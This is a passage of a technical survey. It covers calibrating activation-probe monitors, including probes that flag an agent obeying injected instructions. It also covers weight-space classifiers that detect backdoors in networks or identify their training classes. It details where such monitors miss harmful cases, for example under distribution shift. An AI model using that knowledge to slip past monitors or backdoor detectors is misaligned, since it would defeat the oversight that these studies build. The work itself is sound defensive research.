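The strictest possible choice is r = 1, which puts the threshold at the highest harmless score. It breaks a budget α only if all m cases happen to score below the level that a fraction α of harmless cases exceed. The probability of that is (1 − α)ᵐ, so the operator needs

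(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05

This gives m = 29 for a budget of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. With fewer than m harmless cases, no threshold meets the requirement, and Gao's procedure sets none. Having enough harmless cases does not guarantee how many harmful cases the probe will catch.

Gao applied the rule to four tasks. The table gives the results of the activation probes for three of them.

| What the probe predicts | Harmless cases for calibration | Budget | 95% upper bound | Observed false alarms | Harmful or target cases detected |
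|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 69 | 5% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| High-stakes request | 69 | 10% | 8.8% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| The model will refuse | 372 | 5% | 4.9% | 1.8% | 71.9% |
| The model will refuse | 372 | 10% | 9.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| An agent will obey injected instructions | 100 | 5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| An agent will obey injected instructions | 100 | 10% | 8.9% | 18.7% | 52.6% |

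The fourth task, predicting whether a web-browsing agent would fail, had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for either budget.

In the last row, the observed rate is twice the upper bound. Gao calculates that this would happen only about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so they almost certainly didn't. More calibration data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. An operator has to keep checking the false-alarm rate on current traffic. Cases close to the threshold can also cross it when rounding alters the generated text.

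The agent task also shows that AUROC is a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold. A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but with false alarms limited to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. This can happen if, for example, 5% of harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 95% score below all of them. The AUROC is then 0.95, but any threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% misses every harmful case. However, Gao's result depends on treating ten attempts at the same task as one case, which is stricter than most deployments would require.

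### How many alarms are real

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and uses a probe with the figures from the high-stakes study.

- Harmful requests flagged: 43% of 100 = 43.
- Harmless requests flagged: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999.
- Share of alarms that are real: 43 / 10,042 ≈ 0.4%.

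The language model that detected 55% would do hardly better, with 0.5% of its alarms being real. If a second classifier examined the flagged requests, kept 90% of the harmful ones and cleared 99% of the rest, about 39 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. Then 28% of the alarms would be real, and a team of reviewers could read all 139 or so. This calculation assumes that the two classifiers make independent errors, so they would probably do worse in practice.

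The probe's false-alarm rate would have to be 0.0043% for half of its alarms to be real. Certifying that rate takes about 70,000 independent harmless examples by Gao's rule. A company with a lot of traffic can collect that many, but few research datasets are large enough.

### What activations add to the text

Activations can't contain more information than the full text, but they can make that information easier to use. Gao compared monitors that used only the text with monitors that also used activations. At the 5% budget, activations raised the detection rate by 26 percentage points for high-stakes requests and by 11 for refusals. At the 10% budget, the gains fell to 8 points for high-stakes requests, which could be due to chance, and 4 for refusals. Activations didn't raise the detection rate at either budget for agents facing injected instructions. The text monitor for high-stakes requests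 used only word statistics, so activations might have added less to a stronger one.

Oldfield and colleagues asked, more narrowly, whether a monitor needs the activations that produced the behaviour, or would do as well if the same model read the transcript again. They gave Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models moral questions from an online forum, along with a hint about the answer the user preferred. For cases where the model gave the hinted answer, the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers could check these predictions because they had also asked each question without a hint.

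Their monitors were LoRA adapters (small trainable additions to the model's weights), which can use everything the model computed about a conversation and are more powerful than linear probes. They trained one monitor on the original run and others on three altered versions.

| What the monitor had access to | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| The original run | 0.96–0.98 |
| The same words, packed into a single user message | 0.95–0.97 |
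| The same conversation after an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| A paraphrase of the question | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities | 0.92–0.96 |

The original run performed best for every model, but it beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. A model that read the conversation afterwards had access to most of the information the monitor needed. That second reading requires a full forward pass, while a probe uses activations that already exist. Saving compute is therefore a stronger reason to use a linear probe than access to information the text doesn't reveal.

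The original activations mattered more when paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint made a difference. All monitors did worse on these cases, but the one trained on the original run often had a comparatively large lead. The gap between the two answers' log-probabilities was much less useful, and its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on other cases.

Each answer in these experiments was a single token chosen from two options, so the results may not carry over to longer or more complicated behaviour. Deception would be a good next test, because a deceptive reply may look ordinary. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* cites 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues as showing that probes can detect deception reliably across diverse datasets. Comparing such a probe with a model that rereads the transcript would show how much the probe's success depends on the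 original activations.

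## Why a linear classifier on full weight matrices grows too large

A probe on activations needs a running model and a set of labelled inputs. Sometimes a person has only a file of weights and wants to know what the model can do. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosts over a million of them, and Horwitz and colleagues point out that most have little or no documentation. Someone who needs an image classifier that recognises otters may have to download many candidates and test each one.

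Weight-space learning trains a model on the weights of many networks to predict a fact about new ones, such as a network's accuracy or whether someone has hidden a backdoor in it (a trigger that makes it misbehave). Horwitz and colleagues predict which classes a network learned to recognise. They fine-tuned 4,000 image classifiers, each on a random 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. The task is to decide for each of the 100 classes whether a given network was trained on it, so guessing gets 50% right. Each class makes up only 2% of a network's training data and has a small effect on the weights.

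Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, gives another reason to read weights directly. The weights determine what a network does on every input, while a probe on activations depends on the inputs the researcher chose. Reading the weights could in principle reveal behaviour that none of those inputs would trigger.

### Why weights are hard to compare

The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. In the XOR network from the first section, swapping the two hidden neurons changes the biases from (0, −1) to (−1, 0) and the output weights from (1, −2) to (−2, 1). A layer of 10 neurons has about 3.6 million orderings, and a layer of 768 has about 10¹⁸⁸⁴. Training from random weights is equally likely to end in any of them.

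Reordering the hidden neurons is a serious problem for a linear classifier, which has a fixed coefficient for each position. For example, some networks have one input and two hidden neurons, with both biases at −1 and both outgoing weights at 1. Networks of type A have incoming weights 2 and 0, and networks of type B have 1 and 1. For an input of 1, type A outputs 1 and type B outputs 0. But type A can appear as (2, 0) or as (0, 2), and (1, 1) lies halfway between them, so no straight line can separate both versions of A from B.

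Different starting weights add another kind of irrelevant variation. A trained matrix X is the sum of its starting value S and the change Δ that training made. For a coefficient matrix W, the linear score therefore has two parts:

Σ WᵢⱼXᵢⱼ = Σ WᵢⱼSᵢⱼ + Σ WᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ

If all networks started from the same S, the first part is a constant that the classifier's bias can cancel. If each network had its own S, the first part is noise. Suppose the second part is +1 for networks trained on otters and −1 for the rest, while the first part varies between networks with a standard deviation of 10. The classifier would be right only about 54% of the time. Subtracting each network's S would remove this noise, but a neuron that responds to fur in one network may respond to edges in another, so changes to the same weight would still not be comparable across networks.

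### One coefficient per entry and class

The dense weight classifier, which Horwitz and colleagues call a "dense expert", is the simplest linear classifier for this task. For a weight matrix X, its score for class k is

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼₖ Xᵢⱼ

A linear classifier on a full weight matrix has a separate coefficient for each combination of matrix entry and class. For an m × n matrix and C classes, that is m × n × C coefficients, plus C more if the classifier uses biases.

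Horwitz and colleagues apply it to one layer at a time. A 768 × 768 matrix, a common size in the vision transformers they studied, has 589,824 entries, and with 100 classes the classifier has 58,982,400 coefficients. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix gives 104,857,600. These match the 59 million and 105 million that they report for their transformers and for ResNet-101. (ResNet-101 has no square matrix of that size, but it has several of 2,048 × 512, which contain the same number of entries.)

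The largest example Horwitz and colleagues give is a classifier for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They say the classifier would have 1.4 billion parameters, twice as many as Stable Diffusion itself. A 1,280 × 1,280 matrix and 850 classes would give 1,392,640,000 parameters, which may be how they reached that figure. Stable Diffusion contains matrices of that size, and *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 850 of the 1,000 classes in the same collection for training. The dense classifier whose accuracy Horwitz and colleagues report for these models is smaller, at 210 million parameters, perhaps because it outputs a text embedding instead of one score per class.

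Doubling the width of a square matrix quadruples the number of coefficients. The figures in the table are for 100 classes and four bytes per number. Training with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, takes four times as much memory as the coefficients alone, because it also stores a gradient and two running averages for each coefficient.

| Input to the classifier | Coefficients | Storage | Memory to train with Adam |
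|---|---|---|---|
| One 768 × 768 matrix | 59 million | 0.24 GB | 0.94 GB |
| One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 1.68 billion | 6.7 GB | 27 GB |
| One 16,384 × 16,384 matrix | 26.8 billion | 107 GB | 429 GB |
| All weights of Llama-3.1-405B | 40.5 trillion | 162 TB | 648 TB |

A 100-class probe on activations of width 16,384 has only 1.6 million parameters, because its input is a vector, not a matrix. The parameter count also grows with the number of classes, so a binary classifier on a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix needs 268 million coefficients, which an ordinary GPU can handle.

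### Models that share a start

Horwitz and colleagues found that the classifier can work well if all the networks started from the same weights. They group models into Model Trees, each consisting of one original model and every model fine-tuned from it, directly or through intermediate versions. All models derived from Llama 3 belong to one tree. DINO and MAE, two vision transformers with the same architecture, belong to different trees because each was pretrained separately.

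One experiment tested whether the shared start matters, using two groups of 500 small image classifiers (ResNet9), each trained to distinguish 25 classes drawn at random from the same 50. In one group, each network started from its own random weights. In the other, all started from a single network that had trained for one pass over 25 unrelated classes. A linear classifier then predicted from each network's weights which 25 of the 50 classes the network had learned. Its accuracy was 0.844 for the networks with a shared start and 0.502, almost exactly chance, for those with separate starts.

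The gap is large enough to show that the starting point matters in this setting. The networks with a shared starting point had both their original random weights and a pass of pretraining in common, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible. Horwitz and colleagues suggest that even one pass of pretraining may be enough to remove the unwanted variation. A third group of networks that shared only their random starting weights would help separate the two effects.

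More data helped only if it came from the same tree. The researchers started with 350 training networks from one tree and added networks from up to three others, always testing on the first tree:

| Training networks | Trees they come from | Accuracy on the first tree |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1 | 0.844 |
| 700 | 2 | 0.752 |
| 1,050 | 3 | 0.686 |
| 1,400 | 4 | 0.724 |

The decline wasn't steady, but every mixture did worse than the first tree alone. The classifier has to use the same coefficients for all the trees, even though a given matrix entry can play a different role in each. Shin and colleagues found similar interference in a nonlinear method for four larger trees. Sharing most of the method's parameters among the trees lowered accuracy by 2.84 percentage points on raw weights, but by only 1.67 points after they subtracted each tree's pretrained weights. So the pretrained weights account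 for some, but not all, of the interference.

Work on backdoors provides independent evidence. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, trained linear classifiers to tell clean networks from ones with a hidden trigger. They tried the weights in their original positions and also sorted the numbers in each weight tensor by size, which makes the order of the neurons irrelevant. The scores are AUROC:

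| Networks | Start | Original positions | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | Shared | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | Shared | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Street scenes, vision transformer | Shared | 0.98 | 0.81 |

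Sorting usually helps a great deal when networks have random starts, but with a shared start it destroys some of the useful information in the original positions. Even with random starts, a linear classifier sometimes works without sorting. The unsorted version scored 1.00 on the CIFAR-100 networks and in a competition round on game-playing and control networks trained from random weights. A backdoor may leave a cruder trace than a list of classes does.

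A classifier restricted to one tree can still cover many models. Horwitz and colleagues analysed about 250,000 models on Hugging Face whose parent model is listed. The 20 largest trees contained half of them, and the 196 trees with at least 100 models contained over 70%. These figures leave out models with no listed parent, which most need a tool of this kind. However, researchers can use a model's weights to identify its tree. When Horwitz and colleagues grouped the models in their own collection by the distance between their weights, every model was placed in the right tree.

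### Is the number of parameters the problem?

Horwitz and colleagues call the dense classifier impractical because of how much memory it needs. This objection is weak at 59 million coefficients, since training takes less than 1 GB, but it becomes serious above a billion coefficients.

Another objection is that the classifier has far more coefficients than training examples. Each of their image-classifier trees has 1,000 models, of which 700 are for training. For each class, the classifier fits 589,824 coefficients to 700 yes-or-no labels, one per model, or about 840 coefficients per label. By the count given earlier for activation probes, such a classifier can fit any labelling of the training models, including random labels.

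A penalised probe can do well even with more features than examples. The dense classifier beat chance on all four trees, with accuracies from 61% to 71%, but ProbeX, the smaller method that Horwitz and colleagues propose, does better. They describe the dense classifier only as a single linear layer on the flattened weights, so a carefully tuned penalty might have improved its scores.

Huster and colleagues reduced the number of coefficients directly. Their networks often had tens or hundreds of millions of weights. They ranked individual weights by how well each one separated clean networks from poisoned ones, kept the best 1,000 and trained a logistic regression on those. About 50 training networks were generally enough, but many classifiers trained on about 23 did poorly.

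Selecting so few weights from so many can easily produce a false signal. Suppose there are 25 clean and 25 poisoned networks, and 10 million weights that vary independently and have nothing to do with poisoning. The best 1,000 weights would each have an AUROC above about 0.82 or below 0.18 on those 50 networks. The selection therefore has to use only training networks. Huster and colleagues tested their detectors on separate networks, so this kind of luck doesn't explain their high scores.

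A linear model on raw weights can predict much less accurately than a nonlinear one even when the networks are small. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 30,000 networks on each of four image datasets. Each network had 4,970 weights and its own training settings. They trained predictors of test accuracy on 15,000 networks per dataset, about three times as many examples as weights. On the CIFAR-10 networks, a linear model with its output squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 reached an R² of 0.662 from the raw weights, while boosted decision trees reached 0.970 from the same input.

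Too many coefficients can't be the main reason for the linear model's lower score. The weights contained the information, but not in a form that a linear model could use. The target was accuracy rather than a list of classes, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that a linear classifier for separately initialized networks would still have trouble even with unlimited memory and plenty of networks to train on.

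### Fitting the classifier without its coefficients

There is a standard reply to the memory objection. A linear classifier with an L2 penalty can be fitted without ever storing its coefficients, using only a table of inner products between the training models. The inner product of two matrices, ⟨X, Y⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For one class, the task is to minimise

Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, ⟨W, Xᵢ⟩ + b) + λ‖W‖²

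where Xᵢ is the weight matrix of training model i. The method rests on the fact that the best W is always a weighted sum of the training matrices:

W = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + a₇₀₀X₇₀₀

Any candidate W can be split into a weighted sum of the training matrices Xᵢ and a remainder whose inner product with each Xᵢ is zero. The remainder doesn't change any training score, but it increases the norm of W and therefore the penalty, so the best W has no remainder.

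If two training models have weights X₁ = (2, 1, 0) and X₂ = (0, 1, 2), the coefficients W = X₁ − X₂ = (2, 0, −2) give them scores of 4 and −4. Adding (1, −2, 1), which is at right angles to both X₁ and X₂, changes the coefficients to (3, −2, −1). The scores stay the same, but the squared length of the coefficient vector rises from 8 to 14.

Substituting the sum for W turns both parts of the objective into expressions that involve only the numbers a and the inner products Kᵢⱼ = ⟨Xᵢ, Xⱼ⟩:

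- Score of training model j: Σᵢ aᵢKᵢⱼ + b
- Penalty: λ Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼKᵢⱼ

In the example, K₁₁ and K₂₂ are 5 and K₁₂ is 1. With a = (1, −1), the score of the first model is 5 − 1 = 4, as before.

With 700 models, K has 490,000 entries. Each class needs 700 values of a and a bias, so 100 classes need 70,100 fitted numbers, whatever the matrix width. At width 16,384, a linear classifier on the full matrices would need 26.8 billion coefficients instead. Computing K at that width takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, or roughly a second on a large GPU. Reading the 700 matrices from disk takes longer, since they occupy 376 GB at two bytes per entry. They don't all have to be in memory at once, because an inner product is a sum that can be computed a few rows at a time.

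When the models share starting weights, those weights account for most of each inner product in the table, and rounding can erase the small differences that matter. Subtracting the average training matrix from every model before computing the inner products avoids this. The subtraction doesn't change the best classifier, as long as the penalty excludes the bias.

This solves the memory problem for training, but to score a new model, the researcher still needs its inner product with each of the 700 training models, so those matrices have to stay on disk. They contain seven times as many numbers as the dense classifier for 100 classes. The researcher could instead rebuild W for one class at a time, which requires reading all 700 matrices once per class.

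LoRA models, such as the Stable Diffusion models in this work, are a much better case. LoRA stores the change to a weight matrix as a product BA of two thin matrices. Horwitz and colleagues multiply the two out and work with the full matrix, but inner products don't require that:

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = ⟨B₁ᵀB₂, A₁A₂ᵀ⟩

They used rank 16, so both matrices on the right are 16 × 16. A 1,280 × 1,280 change then takes 40,960 numbers to store instead of 1,638,400. For that layer, all 5,000 models in the 1,000-class collection would take up about 0.8 GB, compared with 5.6 GB for the coefficients of the 1.4-billion-parameter classifier. Storing the changes this way largely removes the memory problem in the example that Horwitz and colleagues use to show that dense classifiers are impractical.

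The statistical problem remains, because the inner products lead to exactly the same classifier. Its coefficients for each class must be a combination of 700 training matrices in a space of 589,824 dimensions. If the trace of otters lies in a direction in which the training models hardly vary, the classifier will miss it. More training models from the same tree would help, but K grows with the square of their number and would have 10 billion entries, or 40 GB, for 100,000 models. The inner products also compare weights position by position, so reordered neurons and different starting weights cause the same problems as before.

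### Replacing the weights with summary statistics

Unterthiner and colleagues avoided the problem of neuron order by summarising each layer with statistics that stay the same when the neurons are reordered. They computed the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of each layer's weights, and the same seven numbers for its biases. This gave 56 features for four layers.

On the CIFAR-10 networks, boosted trees reached an R² of 0.984 from these 56 statistics, better than the 0.970 from all 4,970 weights. The raw weights determine the statistics, so this is another case of existing information becoming easier to use. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that their predictors couldn't compute quantiles from the raw weights, since that requires sorting.

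Predictors trained on these statistics from networks for one image dataset also ranked networks for the other three fairly well, with Kendall's τ between 0.60 and 0.80 (0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one). A predictor trained on only the final-layer statistics of small networks could rank much larger ResNets, though less well, with a τ of 0.28 to 0.59 for test accuracy.

Later studies call this method StatNN and use it as a baseline. It does poorly at identifying training classes. Horwitz and colleagues report these accuracies, where chance is 50%:

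| Model Tree | Dense classifier, one layer | StatNN, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.3% | 63.1% |
| DINO | 61.4% | 51.1% |
| MAE | 66.6% | 50.2% |
| Supervised vision transformer | 66.3% | 52.2% |

Shin and colleagues ran their own version and got similar results, with 65.8% for ResNet-101 and 50.5% to 52.4% for the transformers. This is probably because the summary discards the positions of the weights. The size and spread of a network's weights show whether it trained successfully, but identifying the classes it learned requires knowing which weights changed. Those positions are comparable across models that share a starting point, so discarding them is a mistake.

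### Methods built for reordered neurons

Other methods keep the individual weights but treat all orderings of the neurons alike. Atkinson describes three kinds.

The most direct approach is to add reordered copies of each network to the training data. Atkinson took a small pretrained image classifier, replaced its last 400,000 weights with random ones and retrained it to recognise one class. He repeated this 60,000 times with randomly chosen classes, then trained a transformer with 400 million parameters to identify the class from the retrained weights. The right class was among the transformer's first ten guesses out of 1,000 in 47% of cases. Adding up to 400 reordered copies of each network to the training data raised this to 86.2%.

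Training on every ordering wouldn't help a linear classifier in the same way, because the best solution would give corresponding weights of all neurons in a layer the same coefficient, and the classifier could then use only their sums. In the earlier example, type A and type B both have a sum of 2, so it couldn't tell them apart.

Another approach builds the symmetry into the classifier by sharing parameters between neurons. Atkinson notes that this is efficient but needs careful design for each new architecture. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a network of this type, applied to gradients, that detected backdoors in a difficult set of object-detection models with an AUROC of 0.76.

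Graph methods treat each neuron as a node and each weight as a connection between two nodes. A graph's nodes have no order, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter. These methods work on small networks. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) lists accuracies of 97.6% and 74.5% on two benchmarks for one such method, Neural Graphs, in a version that also uses 128 learned inputs. Each network in these benchmarks has two hidden layers and stores a single image, and the task is to name what the image shows.

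Graph methods also need a lot of memory for large matrices. They have few parameters, because every connection uses the same ones, but they must store a vector for each connection while they run. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 connections. If each vector has 64 numbers, one layer of the graph network needs 151 MB per model, or 19 GB for a batch of 128 models.

Horwitz and colleagues tried Neural Graphs on a single layer of their image classifiers. To fit it on a 24 GB GPU, they had to make these vectors fairly short, and the results were close to random. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) and Shin and colleagues both leave graph methods out of their comparisons because of the computing resources they require and this reported failure. The evidence that graph methods fail on large matrices therefore comes mostly from one attempt under tight memory limits. That attempt shows that they need a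 lot of computing resources at this scale, but they might still work if given more.

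## Reading one weight matrix through learned input vectors

Running a network on a well-chosen input avoids the problem of neuron order. In the earlier example, running the networks on an input of 1 distinguishes type A from type B regardless of neuron order, which no linear classifier on their weights can do.

Several methods build on this by feeding a few probe vectors to each network in a collection and training a classifier on the responses. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) compare this to running unknown software on test inputs instead of reading its code.

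### Probe vectors for a whole network

For a network f and probe vectors p₁ to pₖ, the prediction is

y = C(f(p₁), f(p₂), …, f(pₖ))

where C is a small neural network. Training adjusts C and the probe vectors together. The gradient passes back through each frozen network to its input, and each step changes the probe vectors so that the responses of different kinds of network become easier to tell apart. The inputs and outputs have the same order in every network, so reordering the hidden neurons has no effect.

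Kahana and colleagues tested this on small networks. Two of their collections contain the single-picture networks from the previous section, and the task is to name the handwritten digit or piece of clothing in the picture. Each network takes a position in the picture and outputs the brightness there, so a probe vector is a pair of coordinates. In a third collection, the networks are small image classifiers, the probe vectors are pictures, and the task is to rank the networks by accuracy (scored with Kendall's τ). The fourth row of the table uses probe vectors in which each number is trained freely, and the last row uses ProbeGen, the method Kahana and colleagues propose.

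| Method | Digits | Clothing | Ranking classifiers (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN (summary statistics) | 39.8% | 41.8% | 0.719 |
| Neural Graphs, no probe vectors | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.817 |
| Neural Graphs, 128 probe vectors | 97.6% | 74.5% | 0.885 |
| 128 freely trained probe vectors | 95.5% | 80.8% | 0.889 |
| 128 probe vectors from ProbeGen | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.932 |

The stored pictures suit this approach unusually well. A picture has 784 pixels, and 128 probe vectors give the classifier the brightness at 128 points, so the task becomes ordinary image recognition with most of the pixels missing. The ranking task also has a simple cue, because accurate networks tend to give more confident answers. A classifier that received only the entropy of each response, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, reached a τ of 0.877.

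### Why freely trained probe vectors do poorly

Kahana and colleagues also tried untrained probe vectors, training only the classifier C. They used random positions for the stored pictures and synthetic pictures unlike any real photograph for the image classifiers. These inputs did about as well as trained ones overall, and better on clothing (85.6% against 80.8%).

Their explanation is overfitting. A probe vector for a 32 × 32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 numbers, and training can tune each of them to peculiarities of the training networks; the trained pictures look like noise.

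ProbeGen gives the probe vectors less freedom. Each one comes from a short code zᵢ through a generator G that they all share:

pᵢ = G(zᵢ)

Each code has 32 numbers, and training adjusts both the codes and the generator G. G is a stack of linear layers with no nonlinear function between them, so the 128 pictures can vary in at most 32 independent ways. For pictures, the layers are convolutional, so neighbouring pixels are related.

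A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, but it trains differently. Suppose one number in the generator is a product w = ab. A gradient step of size η changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga, where g is the gradient for w, so w changes by about −ηg(a² + b²). If a and b are equal, this is −2ηgw, so a weight of 1 moves 100 times as fast as a weight of 0.01 with the same gradient. Training therefore tends to strengthen a few patterns and leave the rest near zero, which works like a penalty on complexity. When Kahana and colleagues put nonlinear functions between the layers, test scores fell and the gap between training and test scores grew. The gap was largest when they used no generator.

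Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for the stored pictures, because the 128 probe vectors contain only 256 numbers in total. Free training placed many of the probes far outside the picture, where the network's output is arbitrary, while ProbeGen placed them around the object. Most of ProbeGen's advantage on clothing may come from avoiding such positions, since it beat free training by 6.9 percentage points but random positions by only 2.1.

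ProbeGen needs little computation on small networks. For a batch of 64 networks that each store a picture, it uses 0.02 billion operations, compared with 63.4 billion for Neural Graphs. It needs much more computation on large networks, because training ProbeGen involves running every network forwards and backwards, several at a time. Kahana and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computing power as training a large network.

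They also point out that the outputs must mean the same thing in every network. This rules out the image classifiers from the previous section, each trained on its own 50 classes, because the first output might stand for otters in one network and buses in another.

### One hidden layer instead of the whole network

Horwitz and colleagues avoid both problems with ProbeX (short for "probing expert"), which multiplies the probe vectors by a single hidden weight matrix without running the network. But the inputs and outputs of a hidden layer are hidden neurons, whose order can differ between networks. ProbeX therefore lacks the protection against reordering that whole-network probe vectors offer, and it depends on all the models coming from one Model Tree.

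Horwitz and colleagues write the response to a probe vector u as Xᵀu in the main text of their paper and as Xu in the supplement's proofs. The derivation below uses Xu, where X is an m × n matrix, u has n entries, and Xu has m entries.

The starting point is the dense weight classifier:

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼₖ Xᵢⱼ

Now take r probe vectors and give each response its own matrix Eₗ, with one row per class and m columns. The class scores are the sum

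y = Σₗ Eₗ X uₗ

With n probe vectors, the new formula can do exactly what the dense classifier does. Let u₁ be (1, 0, 0, …), u₂ be (0, 1, 0, …) and so on. Then Xuₗ is the l-th column of X, and Eₗ can hold the dense classifier's coefficients for that column. The dense classifier can also reproduce every score from the new formula, because each score is a weighted sum of the entries of X.

This equivalence saves nothing, because the matrices Eₗ together contain all the dense classifier's coefficients and the probe vectors come on top. Using only 128 probe vectors for a 768 × 768 matrix and 100 classes reduces the total from 59 million to 9.9 million. Nearly all of that is in the matrices Eₗ, so ProbeX splits each of them into three factors:

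Eₗ = T Mₗ Vᵀ

V has m rows and 128 columns and shortens each response to 128 numbers. Mₗ is a 128 × 128 matrix that belongs to one probe vector. T turns the result, an encoding of 128 numbers, into class scores. All the probe vectors share V and T, so only the small Mₗ is separate. The linear version of ProbeX is then

y = T Σₗ Mₗ Vᵀ X uₗ

### The Tucker decomposition

The dense classifier's coefficients form a three-dimensional block, with one axis for the rows of the weight matrix, one for its columns and one for the classes. A Tucker decomposition describes such a block with a short list of patterns along each axis and a smaller block, called the core, which says how strongly each combination of three patterns counts:

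Wᵢⱼₖ = Σ Tₖₐ Mₐᵦₗ Vᵢᵦ Uⱼₗ

The sum runs over a, b and l, with b written as β in the subscripts. The columns of V are the row patterns, the probe vectors in U are the column patterns, the columns of T are the class patterns, and the stacked matrices Mₗ are the core. Substituting this W into the dense classifier's formula and reordering the sums gives the linear ProbeX formula, so linear ProbeX is a dense classifier whose coefficients must have this form. LoRA similarly writes a matrix, which has two axes, as the product of two thin matrices.

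A 2 × 2 example with one probe vector and one row pattern shows how the patterns replace coefficients. Let X have rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), and take u = (1, −1) and v = (2, 1).

- Response: Xu = (3 − 1, 0 − 2) = (2, −2).
- Shortened response: v·Xu = 4 − 2 = 2.

A dense classifier gets the same result with the coefficients (2, −2) for the first row of X and (1, −1) for the second, since 6 − 2 + 0 − 2 = 2. Each of these coefficients is an entry of v times an entry of u. For a 768 × 768 matrix, the two vectors would have 1,536 numbers in total and determine 589,824 coefficients.

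With all 128 probe vectors and 128 row patterns, the classifier depends on X only through the table VᵀXU, which has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, one for every 36 entries of X. The classifier cannot use information about X that the table leaves out, whatever the class. With 100 classes, the class axis is not really compressed, because 128 class patterns are enough to describe all the classes in full.

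Training the factors together makes the problem non-convex, as with a learned projection in front of an activation probe.

### What the ReLU changes

The version of ProbeX that Horwitz and colleagues use has a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, after the shortening step:

y = T Σₗ Mₗ ReLU(Vᵀ X uₗ)

The ReLU makes ProbeX a neural network with one hidden layer, so no dense linear classifier can match it in general. If fine-tuning changes an entry of VᵀXU by +2 in one model and −2 in another, a linear classifier's score must change by equal amounts in opposite directions. With the ReLU, ProbeX can use a pair of probe vectors, u and −u, to measure the size of a response regardless of its sign.

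Adding the ReLU to ProbeX raised accuracy from 56.4% to 89.8% on models with classes not seen in training, but only from 95.3% to 97.3% on models with classes that were. Both results are for Stable Diffusion models, and Horwitz and colleagues don't give the same comparison for image classifiers.

### Counting the parameters

For a 768 × 768 matrix, 100 classes and 128 for all three inner dimensions, the count is:

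| Part | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probe vectors U | 768 × 128 | 98,304 |
| Shared projection V | 768 × 128 | 98,304 |
| Matrices Mₗ | 128 × 128 × 128 | 2,097,152 |
| Output matrix T | 128 × 100 | 12,800 |
| Total | | 2,306,560 |

The dense classifier has 58,982,400 coefficients, about 25 times as many. Only U and V grow with the weight matrix, and their size depends on the sum of the matrix's dimensions rather than the product. At width 16,384, the same formula gives 6,304,256 parameters, compared with 26.8 billion for the dense classifier.

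That last figure is only a calculation, as Horwitz and colleagues tested nothing near that width. 128 probe vectors may not be enough at that width, because the table of 16,384 numbers would have to summarise 268 million matrix entries.

In this setting, ProbeX has fewer parameters than the dense classifier but needs more multiplications. For each 768 × 768 matrix it needs about 90 million, most of them to compute XU, while the dense classifier needs 59 million. For LoRA models, the product can be computed as B(Au), which for rank 16 and a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix takes a fortieth of the multiplications needed with the full matrix.

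### The Model Jungle

To test ProbeX, Horwitz and colleagues built the Model Jungle, a dataset of 14,000 models in five Model Trees. Most networks in existing collections were small and started from their own random weights, so each was its own tree.

Four of the trees contain the 4,000 image classifiers from the previous section, 1,000 in each. Horwitz and colleagues chose each model's training settings at random, including one of seven learning rates and two to nine passes over the data. This variation matters because a classifier trained on models with identical settings might fail on models from a public website.

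The fifth tree contains 10,000 Stable Diffusion models, each fine-tuned with LoRA on 5 to 10 pictures from a single ImageNet class. Half of the models cover 200 classes, mostly animal breeds, with 25 models per class. The other half cover 1,000 classes, with five models per class. The models were fine-tuned from versions 1.2 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, so this tree has several levels, as real model trees do.

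Horwitz and colleagues used 70% of the models for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. For the Stable Diffusion models, they also set aside some classes entirely.

### Accuracy on image classifiers

The task is again to predict each network's training classes, where chance is 50%. *What Linear Probes Miss* independently reran ProbeX with five random seeds, which provides a check on the original scores.

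| Model Tree | Dense classifier | ProbeX | ProbeX, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.3% | 84.2% | 81.6% |
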